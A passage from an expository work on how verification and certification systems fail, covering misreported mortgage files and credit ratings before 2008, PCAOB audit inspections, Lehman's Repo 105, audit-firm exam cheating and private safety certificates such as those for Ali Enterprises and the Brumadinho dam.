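Other details in a loan file also affect the risk. People are quicker to stop paying for a house they do not live in, and a borrower who takes out a second mortgage to cover the deposit has none of their own money to lose. Suppose the porter borrows $240,000 on a first mortgage and the remaining $60,000 on a second. If the file leaves out the second loan, investors see a debt of 80% of the house's value instead of 100%. If prices then fall 10%, the porter owes $30,000 more than the house is worth.

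In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013) compared the information given to investors about roughly 1.9 million loans from 2005 to 2007 with the borrowers' credit bureau records. They counted a loan as falsely owner-occupied if the borrower's postal code at the bureau never matched the house's during the first year. They counted a second mortgage as hidden if it appeared in the bureau's records, began within 45 days of the first, and was missing from the investors' data. By these measures, more than 6% of the loans reported as owner-occupied were not, and more than 7% of those reported as having no second mortgage had a hidden one. In the journal version, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) estimated that 7–14% of loans had false information about housing equity, and found that those loans defaulted at a rate 70% higher than similar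 ones.

Some of these mismatches may be mistakes at the credit bureau. The Atlanta Fed (2013) pointed out that the opposite mismatch, where the investors' data showed a second mortgage that the bureau had missed, was just as common. It considered public property records more reliable. Griffin and Maturana (2016) used those records in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* and got a much higher figure. About 48% of loans had at least one of three faults: an unreported second mortgage, a false occupancy status or an overstated appraisal. Misreported loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent, and misreporting was about as common in fully documented loans as in low-documentation ones.

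An appraisal is an opinion, so the appraisals are the least certain part of the 48%. But Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that 45% of appraisals for purchases exactly equalled the purchase price and that practically none fell below it. On average, the appraisals were 5% higher than a computer model's estimates. Some sales with low appraisals probably fell through and never entered the data, which could explain why low appraisals are missing, but not why nearly half of the rest exactly matched the price the lender needed. The porter's house will therefore almost certainly be appraised at $300,000 or a little more.

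It is less clear who was deceiving whom. In two-thirds of Griffin and Maturana's cases of an unreported second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans, so it must have had the information. Piskorski and colleagues likewise concluded that the false statements probably entered late, after the lender had the facts. But Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that records of loans that lenders had kept also left out more than 40% of second mortgages. The records were more accurate on this point for low-documentation loans that lenders had sold than for similar loans they had kept. Lenders had little reason to falsify records of loans they kept, so some of what looks like fraud on investors may have been bad record-keeping, although the omissions made the bonds riskier either way.

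### What Clayton found

Before buying a pool of loans, an investment bank could pay a due-diligence firm to re-read some of the files. The largest firm doing these back-checks was Clayton Holdings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, published Clayton's results in its final report in 2011.

Banks usually had Clayton check only a sample of the loans in a pool. Its reviewers compared each file with the lender's own lending guidelines. Between January 2006 and June 2007, they reviewed 911,039 loans. Of these, 54% met the guidelines, and another 18% fell short but had compensating strengths, such as a borrower with large savings. The remaining 28% failed. The banks bought 39% of the failed loans anyway, or about 11% of all the loans Clayton had reviewed.

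The loans outside the sample matter more. Suppose a bank buys 1,000 loans and has 100 checked. At Clayton's average rates, 28 fail, and the bank accepts 11 of those anyway and sends back 17. The 900 unchecked loans all go into the trust. If they are similar to the sample, about 252 of them would also have failed, so the check has removed 17 of about 280 bad loans. Banks often picked loans for the sample because they looked doubtful, so the unchecked ones may have been better than this. Still, a 28% failure rate in a sample is normally a reason to check the rest.

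According to the Commission, some banks used the failures to bargain for a lower price on the pool. The prospectuses the Commission reviewed did not give investors Clayton's results. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, thought that banks accepted loans that had failed Clayton's review to stay on good terms with lenders, who could take their next pool to a competitor. He also told the Commission that Clayton had offered its findings to the rating agencies, but that none accepted because an agency that acted on them would have lost business to the others.

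### Ratings and the people who paid for them

When a pool of loans loses money, the junior bonds take the first losses, and the senior bonds lose money only after the junior bonds are wiped out. An agency rating the deal has to decide how large the junior share must be for the senior bonds to deserve AAA. A smaller junior share lets the bank sell more of the pool as AAA bonds, which fetch the highest price.

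Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. Since then the large agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, have mostly charged the issuer. A car company that sells bonds can hardly do without the big agencies, so no single one of its ratings matters much to them. Mortgage bonds, by contrast, came from a few investment banks that brought dozens of deals a year. A bank could show a proposed deal to several agencies, see what rating each would give it, and pay only the agencies whose ratings it liked, a practice called rating shopping. In 2011 the Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron's board published documents from its investigation of the mortgage crisis, including an August 2004 Standard & Poor's email about adjusting the firm's rating criteria because it was in danger of losing deals.

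The agencies also made their rating models available to the banks. A banker could change the mix of loans and rerun the model until the senior bond just reached AAA. Every model overstates the risk of some kinds of loan and understates the risk of others. A banker searching for the cheapest pool that passes will drop the first kind and add more of the second, without needing to know why those loans score well. The finished deals therefore contain more of the model's mistakes than a random set of loans would, and those mistakes all understate the risk.

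The agencies did not always stick to their models either. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds or loans, often made up of the lower-rated slices of mortgage deals. It compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency's own model would have allowed as AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The agency often adjusted the model's result upwards. The usual legitimate reasons for an adjustment, such as an unusually able CDO manager, explained little of it, and the deals that did worst in the model got the largest increases. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang calculated that, on average, the AAA slices had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

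The Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A downgraded bond can still pay in full, and losses on AAA bonds backed directly by mortgages were much smaller than the downgrades suggest. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) puts these bonds' total losses at an average of 2.3% by 2013, which is still far too high for AAA. The senior slices of mortgage CDOs did far worse.

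### A hundred loans

A bond could look very safe and still be very exposed, as a simple example shows. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, and each default loses half of the loan's value. Junior bonds worth 10% of the pool take the first losses. Twenty defaults lose the value of ten loans, which is exactly enough to use up the junior bonds, so the senior bond loses money only if more than 20 loans default.

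| Assumption about defaults | Average default risk | Chance that the senior bond loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% for each loan | 5% | about 2 in 100 million |
| Independent, 15% for each loan | 15% | about 7% |
| A one-in-ten chance of a shock that lifts every loan to 30% | 5% | about 10% |

In the first row, the senior bond is safer than its AAA rating requires. The second row assumes that the files are badly wrong and the borrowers are three times as risky as they look. In the third row, the files can be accurate. The average risk is still 5%, because each loan has a risk of only about 2.2% without the shock. But the loans now tend to fail together, as they would if house prices fell across the whole country, and the senior bond is about five million times as likely to lose money as in the first row.

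An agency that checks only the average default rate cannot tell the first row from the third. A CDO makes the problem worse because it is built from the slices that such a shock would wipe out, all at the same time.

### A default model that stopped working

The agencies' models, like the lenders' own, were fitted to the records of past loans. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) measured how such a model performed after lenders adapted to what investors could see. This is probably the most direct measurement of Goodhart's law in the mortgage chain, and the effect can occur without anyone lying.

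Suppose 100 people with the same credit score and the same deposit apply for a loan. Sixty have secure jobs and a default risk of 4%, and forty have insecure jobs and a risk of 14%. A lender that will keep the loans asks about jobs and lends only to the sixty. A statistician later uses the lender's records, which contain scores, deposits and defaults but not jobs, to build a model that predicts a 4% default rate for people with this score and deposit. Then the lender starts selling its loans. Investors see the score and the deposit but nothing about jobs, so the lender stops asking and lends to all 100. The default rate rises to 8%, but the model still predicts 4%. Every number in the loan files is true, but the model's accuracy depended on a job check that was never in its data and that the lender no longer makes.

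Rajan and colleagues looked for this pattern in securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of their loans. They could not observe what lenders knew about borrowers, so they looked for signs of it in interest rates. A lender that knows something worrying about a borrower charges more, so the rate reflects information that the credit score does not. Over the period, lenders came to set rates using only the variables they reported to investors. As securitisation increased, the interest rate became a worse predictor of default.

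*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* fitted a statistical default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and used it to predict defaults on later ones. The model systematically predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall was among borrowers for whom a lender's own enquiries mattered most, such as those with little documentation. In a summary from the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Uday Rajan blamed models that had ignored changes in lenders' incentives to collect this kind of information.

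Falling house prices would also make an old model predict too few defaults, and they explain some of the error. They don't explain as well why interest rates lost their predictive power, or why the error was concentrated where lenders' enquiries had mattered. However, default models have also failed when private securitisation hardly existed, so lenders' behaviour cannot be the only cause.

Refitting the model every year would have helped less than one might expect. Defaults take a year or two to show up, so even the newest data would have described lenders who were more careful than the current ones. Regulators who rely on such models have the same problem, including those who let banks use their own models to set their capital. Rajan and colleagues warn that lenders can undermine a rule based on such a model just by responding to it.

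### Fraud or a bad guess about house prices

The main alternative to gaming as an explanation for the crash is that nearly everyone made the same honest mistake about house prices. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) reviewed what investment-bank analysts wrote during the boom. The analysts generally understood that a fall in house prices would be disastrous for mortgage bonds, but thought it unlikely. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) goes further and argues that any deception in the marketing of the bonds had little or no effect on investors' decisions.

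The hundred-loan example gives this view considerable support. Suppose that honest loans default at 5%, and that 48% of the loans in the pool are misreported and have the 51% higher default risk that Griffin and Maturana measured for such loans. The average default risk rises to about 6.2%. If defaults are independent, the senior bond still has less than a one in a million chance of losing money. Misreporting on that scale would have hurt holders of the junior bonds, but it could not have brought down the AAA bonds without a shock that hit most of the loans at once.

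However, the shock was not entirely independent of the gaming. *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?*, a separate paper by Griffin and Maturana (2016), looked at the ZIP codes where lenders with high rates of misreporting were most active. Relative to other ZIP codes, house prices there rose 75% more between 2003 and 2006 and fell 90% more from 2007 to 2012. Several tests of causation pointed to the lending, rather than to these lenders choosing places where prices were already about to soar. If the porter and a thousand others can buy houses only because of false incomes, their demand raises prices across the area, including for honest borrowers.

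Honest mistakes also don't explain the waivers at Clayton or the adjustments that Griffin and Tang found, since a bank that waives in a loan that failed review already knows what is wrong with it. Many underwriters admitted in settlements with the Justice Department that they had knowingly put false figures in prospectuses, according to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), which summarises a later review by Griffin.

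Rating shopping also blurs the distinction between honest mistakes and dishonesty. Suppose three agencies make honest forecasts of how far house prices could fall, and one is more optimistic than the others. That agency will require the smallest cushion against losses, so it will win the most business. The AAA ratings that reach investors can then be too generous even if nobody is dishonest. Most of the people who were wrong about house prices were probably sincere, but the market still rewarded them for the mistake.

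### Who should choose the rater

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, to stop issuers from choosing which agency first rated their bonds. A board under the SEC would have assigned an agency to each new mortgage bond or similar product. The issuer would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings from any agency it chose.

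The argument for assigning raters is that a strict agency would no longer lose customers, but an agency with a guaranteed share of the work could have less reason to do it well, unless the board can tell accurate raters from inaccurate ones. That is hard when AAA bonds are supposed to fail once in a generation. Investors might also have mistaken an assignment for a government endorsement. A field experiment in Gujarat tested random assignment of pollution auditors, but nobody has tried it for bond ratings. Even an independent rater would have received the same loan file, which listed the porter's income as $5,150 and showed no second mortgage, so assignment would have needed a better back-check than Clayton's clients were willing to pay for.

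The proposal was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. Instead, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC to study the matter and then set up an assignment system, unless it found a better alternative. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round-table discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC has never set up the system. It did tighten its conflict-of-interest rules in 2014, for instance by barring an agency's sales staff from taking part in rating decisions. Another rule lets agencies that the issuer has not hired see the same data and publish their own ratings, but they have seldom done so because nobody pays them for the work.

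A return to ratings funded by investors' subscriptions would not necessarily make ratings stricter. Banks and insurers may want generous ratings too, because the rules let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Few investors want to pay for ratings, since everyone knows a rating once it has moved the market. A few small agencies still sell their ratings to investors, but for most bonds, including those that Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rate, the issuer chooses the agency and pays it.

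## Inspecting the auditors after 2002

After Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors but subjected the auditors to outside inspection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers the firms auditing companies on American markets, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them. Before that, the large firms had mostly reviewed one another. The SEC approves the board's rules, standards and budget. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) lists a similar board for AI among the proposals that a US government consultation received.

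The Act also moved the choice of auditor from management to the audit committee, a group of independent directors. It bars auditors from most consulting for audit clients, including bookkeeping, systems design and valuations, but they can still give tax advice if the committee approves.

Section 404 of the Act deals with internal controls, the routines that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. For example, a company might bar the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details from approving the payment. Management has to report every year on whether these controls work, and at larger companies the auditor has to give its own opinion. If the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a gap that could let a serious misstatement through, the opinion must be adverse.

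### What the control audits cost

Companies soon complained about the cost of section 404. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, report that the board's first standard for control audits was criticized for duplicated work and very high fees. The board's own inspectors examined these criticisms in 2006 and agreed. In November 2007 the board introduced a leaner standard, which let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas and do less work at small, simple companies.

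Adverse opinions on controls became rarer between 2005 and 2009, perhaps because companies had fixed their weaknesses or because auditors had stopped finding them. The SEC suspected the second explanation, and some evidence supported it. According to research that DeFond and Lennox cite, only 32% of companies that had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related weakness in their controls while the accounts were wrong. In 2010 the board told its inspectors to examine control audits more closely.

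Small companies escaped most of the cost. As the 2017 published version of DeFond and Lennox's paper explains, the auditor's opinion on controls was compulsory only if a company's public float, roughly the value of the shares that outsiders hold, exceeded $75 million. A company with a float of $76 million therefore has a reason to shrink slightly, because doing so would spare it a large bill.

### Whether inspection improved audits

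Every firm that audits American listed companies is subject to inspection, so researchers cannot compare inspected American firms with uninspected ones. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must also register with the PCAOB, but some governments would not let the board's inspectors in. Auditors whom the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive, reported more material weaknesses, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. Before inspections began, the two groups of auditors showed no observable difference. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

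This comparison is weaker than an experiment because countries that keep inspectors out may differ from the rest in ways that only began to matter later. But Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries and found that a foreign auditor's first inspection also improved its audits of clients not listed in the United States. An auditor gains little by tidying its files on those clients for the PCAOB, so the result suggests that the inspected firms changed how they worked in general.

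DeFond and Lennox used inspection reports on American audits to calculate, for each firm, the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had faulted the work on internal controls. A firm with a higher deficiency rate went on to give more adverse opinions, even after they allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Moving from the 10th percentile of deficiency rates to the 90th raised the predicted chance of an adverse opinion from 2.0% to 5.2%.

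A criticised firm could produce that pattern by issuing adverse opinions just to look strict. DeFond and Lennox tested for this. Adverse opinions became more common among clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, where such opinions were warranted. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better inspection reports afterwards, so issuing them to look strict would not have worked. Audit fees also rose after critical reports, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, but the rise was statistically significant only for the larger firms that the board inspects every year.

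Investors also seem to have noticed the inspections. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move further when it announces unexpectedly good or bad earnings. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tested this using the fact that inspections reached different companies at different times. DeFond and Lennox cite the paper as finding that share prices did move further.

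Auditors have been less impressed. In interviews with other researchers, many claimed that the findings reflected differences in professional judgement, which the board denies. Most studies of American audits before DeFond and Lennox's had also found little effect. On the whole, the evidence suggests that inspection improves the average quality of audits, most clearly for control audits and for foreign firms, but it doesn't show how well inspection works against an auditee or auditor determined to get round it.

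### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had been shrinking its balance sheet for reporting dates since about 2001, and Sarbanes-Oxley did not stop the practice. By mid-2007, investors and rating agencies were watching the bank's leverage, its assets divided by its equity. Lehman owned a lot of property and loans that it could not sell without large losses, so it borrowed against safer securities and recorded this borrowing as sales of those securities.

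Banks often borrow for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back. In an ordinary repo the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash counts as a debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. It argued that handing over this much made the deal a sale, so it took the securities off its balance sheet and recorded no debt.

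Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 4, and does such a deal for 10 (ignoring the extra cushion and the interest):

| Stage | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 100 | 96 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 of securities become 10 of cash | 100 | 96 | 4 | 25 |
| Reporting date, after the cash has repaid other debt | 90 | 86 | 4 | 22.5 |
| Days later, after the bank borrows 10 and buys the securities back | 100 | 96 | 4 | 25 |

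With an ordinary repo, the bank would have owed the same amount, but it would have recorded a new debt of 10 before repaying an old debt of 10, and its leverage on the reporting date would have been 25.

Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, and the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine why. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) gives the amounts. The leverage figures are for net leverage, which excludes some assets, including goodwill, and divides the rest by tangible equity.

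| Quarter ending | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The deals usually lasted seven to ten days and cost more than ordinary repos with the same securities and much the same lenders, so Lehman had no financial reason to prefer them. Late in February 2008, the head of one trading group asked a colleague for another $2 billion, adding, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." No American law firm would give Lehman an opinion that these were true sales. Lehman relied instead on an opinion from a London firm under English law, and sent securities from its American businesses to London so that the deals could be done there.

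Lehman also had internal limits on the practice, including a rule that the quarter-end total should not exceed 120% of the average. Valukas found no business reason for these limits except to keep the deals from attracting attention, and Lehman broke the limits anyway.

Ernst & Young (EY), Lehman's auditor, knew about the policy. In its working papers, EY treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 as material, and Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9. On 12 June 2008 a Lehman executive, Matthew Lee, told EY that the bank had used $50 billion of these deals at the end of the quarter. EY met the audit committee the next day and did not mention what Lee had said. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to sue EY for professional negligence. According to Accountancy Age, EY replied that its last audit was for the year to November 2007 and that those accounts were fairly presented under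 American accounting rules.

The first half of the reply has some merit, because an auditor only reviews quarterly accounts, which takes much less work than an audit. But the accounts for November 2007 were annual accounts, which EY did audit, and they left out $38.6 billion. Valukas did not decide whether the deals met the accounting standard, because accounts can follow a standard and still mislead. Lehman also stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repos as loans. An auditor who knew about Repo 105 could have seen that this was untrue without having to judge whether the accounts were fair. In 2015 EY paid $10 million to settle the New York attorney general's case over its Lehman work.

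An inspector might not have caught this. PCAOB inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, and Lehman had contracts, a written policy and a legal opinion to show. In 2011, American standard-setters removed the test that Lehman had used to count the deals as sales.

### The list of audits to be inspected

An audit firm can get better inspection results by improving all of its audits or by finding out which ones the inspectors will inspect. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied the checks that firms run on their own staff and found that teams could often predict them. Teams put extra effort into the audits that the firm later selected. After a good rating, their effort fell back to its old level.

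After poor results in PCAOB inspections, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee in 2015 who brought confidential information about that year's inspections. According to the SEC's orders, KPMG staff then used contacts at the board to obtain its secret lists of audits to be inspected in the next two years. In 2016, senior partners had colleagues go back over the listed audits. KPMG had already issued its opinions on those accounts, but it could still change the paperwork because auditors have 45 days after that to complete their files. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a partner who had heard that a client was on the new list reported it and KPMG told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on training exams.

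A firm that has the list of audits to be inspected can greatly lower its published deficiency rate by repairing only a few of them. Suppose it does 1,000 audits a year, 400 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 50, of which 20 are deficient. If the firm repairs half of those 20 in time, its published rate falls from 40% to 20%, while the true rate across all its audits falls only to 39%. If the firm changed only the files, the repaired audits may be no better than before.

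### Cheating on professional exams

Audit firms test their staff on accounting rules and ethics, and regulators rely on that training. The SEC found in 2019 that KPMG auditors had sent one another the answers to training exams, including exams on extra training the SEC had required after an earlier audit failure. Some had also lowered the pass mark by editing the web link that contained it, and a few of them passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

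EY's case was larger. In June 2022 it admitted to the SEC that 49 employees had sent or received answers to the ethics exams required for accounting licences, and that hundreds more had cheated on other courses. When the SEC asked about cheating in 2019, EY implied that it had no current problem, although someone had just reported one internally. EY paid $100 million, the largest penalty the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm.

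Hundreds of people at KPMG's Dutch firm, including partners and the head of the audit practice, shared answers between 2017 and 2022. The PCAOB fined the firm $25 million in April 2024, a record for the board, partly because the firm had given investigators false information about what its leaders knew.

None of these orders found that a particular audit went wrong because of copied answers. Many of the people involved were probably competent and regarded the exams as a chore. But the exam results no longer distinguished them from colleagues who had learned nothing, and both firms had misled the investigators who asked about the cheating.

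### Wirecard and BF Borgers

Inspectors focus heavily on difficult matters such as estimates, but two of the worst recent failures involved very basic steps. One of the cheapest checks in auditing is confirming that a company has the cash it claims. The auditor writes to the bank to ask for the balance, and the bank replies directly to the auditor.

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold large sums in Asia through a trustee. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for several years EY's German firm had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money to confirm the balances. It had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, which told EY that the documents for those accounts were fake. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably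 did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

EY said the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world, and might have escaped even a thorough audit. That defence is reasonable if the auditors received a forged reply from a bank, but weak if nobody wrote to the bank. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

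BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of listed clients, often did not do the audit at all. According to the SEC's order of May 2024, its staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The failures affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm and its owner together paid $14 million, or less than $10,000 a filing, and the SEC permanently banned both from auditing listed companies. As with Andersen, all the clients had to find another auditor at once.

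### The PCAOB in 2026

Inspection results have improved sharply in the past two years. The usual measure is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of the inspection report. It is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. For 2025, PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the rates:

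| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

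A deficient audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. If an auditor never checks the stock in a warehouse, the audit is deficient even if all the stock is there. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, also cautions that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), so the deficiency rate is not an estimate for all audits. The rate can change because audit quality changes, because inspectors become more or less strict, or because they choose different audits. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit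 firms this year*, but their audits probably did not get twice as bad in two years.

EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, and the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that a fall like the Big Four's in 2025 would happen by chance. The essay's explanation, which it presents as speculation, is that the firms persuaded the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge draft reports in private, and the Big Four's final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier.

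The calculation makes luck unlikely but doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. Small American firms with no political influence also improved a great deal, which suggests that special treatment of the Big Four is not the full explanation. In Canada, where a different regulator inspects audits, the share with significant findings fell only slightly, from 24% to 23%, after a large fall the year before, according to CPAB (2026). Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would help to identify the cause, and the audit committees of the firms' clients are free to ask for them. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results.

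Much of the doubt comes from what has happened to the board since 2025. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. Erica Williams, the chair, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), and roughly halved the members' pay. Atkins argues that regulators must not burden businesses excessively, and listed companies do pay most of the board's costs.

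Enforcement has fallen faster than the budget. The board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) dates 98% of the year's PCAOB penalties to the months before Williams left.

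The new board also wants to change what inspectors look at. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the board asked for comments on focusing inspections more on firms' quality-control systems. In July it appointed an Inspections Modernization Council to advise it. A good system should improve every audit a firm does, including those that inspectors never review. But if reviews of systems replace most reviews of audit files, inspectors will mainly be checking paperwork about controls, as in Michael Power's account of audit as ritual, and a bad firm can still produce paperwork, as BF Borgers did.

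## Private certificates for factories, dams and buildings

A German clothing retailer that sells jeans from Karachi cannot see whether the factory keeps its fire exits unlocked. It can send its own inspector, trust Pakistan's labour inspectorate, or ask the factory for a certificate from a private firm. Many retailers have asked for certificates since the 1990s, when campaigners exposed child labour and dangerous conditions at the suppliers of well-known brands. Governments also rely on private inspectors, for instance for dams and building materials, so they can employ fewer engineers themselves.

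Private inspection is much older than these supply chains. Marine insurers founded RINA, an Italian certifier, in Genoa in 1861 as a register of ships. The German TÜV companies grew out of associations that steam boiler owners founded from 1866 onwards to inspect their members' boilers. Insurers want to know about a rotten hull because they will have to pay if the ship is wrecked. Factories now usually pay for their own inspections, much as bond issuers pay for their ratings, and a factory that needs a certificate to keep its biggest customer mainly wants the certificate.

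A certificate also covers less than most people assume. Suppose a toy factory gets one after a two-day visit in March. The inspectors looked at the main building, talked to 20 of the 400 workers and checked the points listed in the standard. They did not look at the dormitory across the road or the workshop that paints the toys, and they don't know what happened after they left. The small print may mention these limits, but the buyer in Germany sees only that the factory is certified.

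### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. The News International reported that hundreds of workers were locked inside. Three weeks earlier, RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions written by Social Accountability International, an American non-profit. The standard covers matters such as health and safety, child labour, working hours and pay. Certification follows an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation, according to *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012).

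A subcontractor did the audit for RINA, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group. The factory's main buyer, the German discount chain KiK, could therefore point to a certificate that RINA, an Italian company, had issued on the basis of another company's visit. Under SA8000 the factory normally hires and pays the certifier, so none of these companies worked for the factory's workers.

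Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on days auditors came. This is one worker's account, given to a campaign that later filed a complaint against RINA, so it needs some caution. But it shows how little an expected visit can prove. If a manager keeps an exit locked on 290 of 300 working days, an inspector who turns up on a random day has a 97% chance of finding it locked, while one who announces the visit will probably find it open.

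RINA defended its conduct when the complaint came, Just Style (2018) reported. The best argument for an assessor in its position is that the fire was arson. In September 2020 an antiterrorism court in Karachi sentenced two former political party workers to death for starting it and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that the owners received no sentence. In 2023 the Sindh High Court upheld the death sentences and acquitted the gatekeepers. No social auditor could have predicted an arson attack, but part of the auditor's job was to check that people could get out of the building in a fire, whatever its cause.

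The complaint against RINA went to Italy's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on multinational companies, which can mediate but cannot order payment. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have provided payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. KiK had agreed in 2016 to pay the victims more than $5 million. In 2019, a Dortmund court rejected a separate claim against KiK by survivors and relatives because it came too late under Pakistani law.

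### The Brumadinho dam

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, stored wet waste from its Córrego do Feijão iron mine, near the town of Brumadinho, behind a dam built partly on the waste itself. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 272 people, including two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, one of the German TÜV companies, had certified that the dam was stable. Brazilians call the document a declaration of stability, but it works as a certificate because an outside engineer signs it.

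The engineers assessed the dam by calculating a factor of safety, which is the strength of the dam divided by the forces that would make it slide. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail. This kind of waste can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid, so engineers calculate a separate factor for that danger. According to Brazilian prosecutors, this factor was 1.09 in 2018, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The difference matters because the strength of wet waste is hard to measure. If the true strength is 10% below the estimate, a factor of 1.3 becomes 1.17 and the dam stands, but 1.09 becomes 0.98 and it fails.

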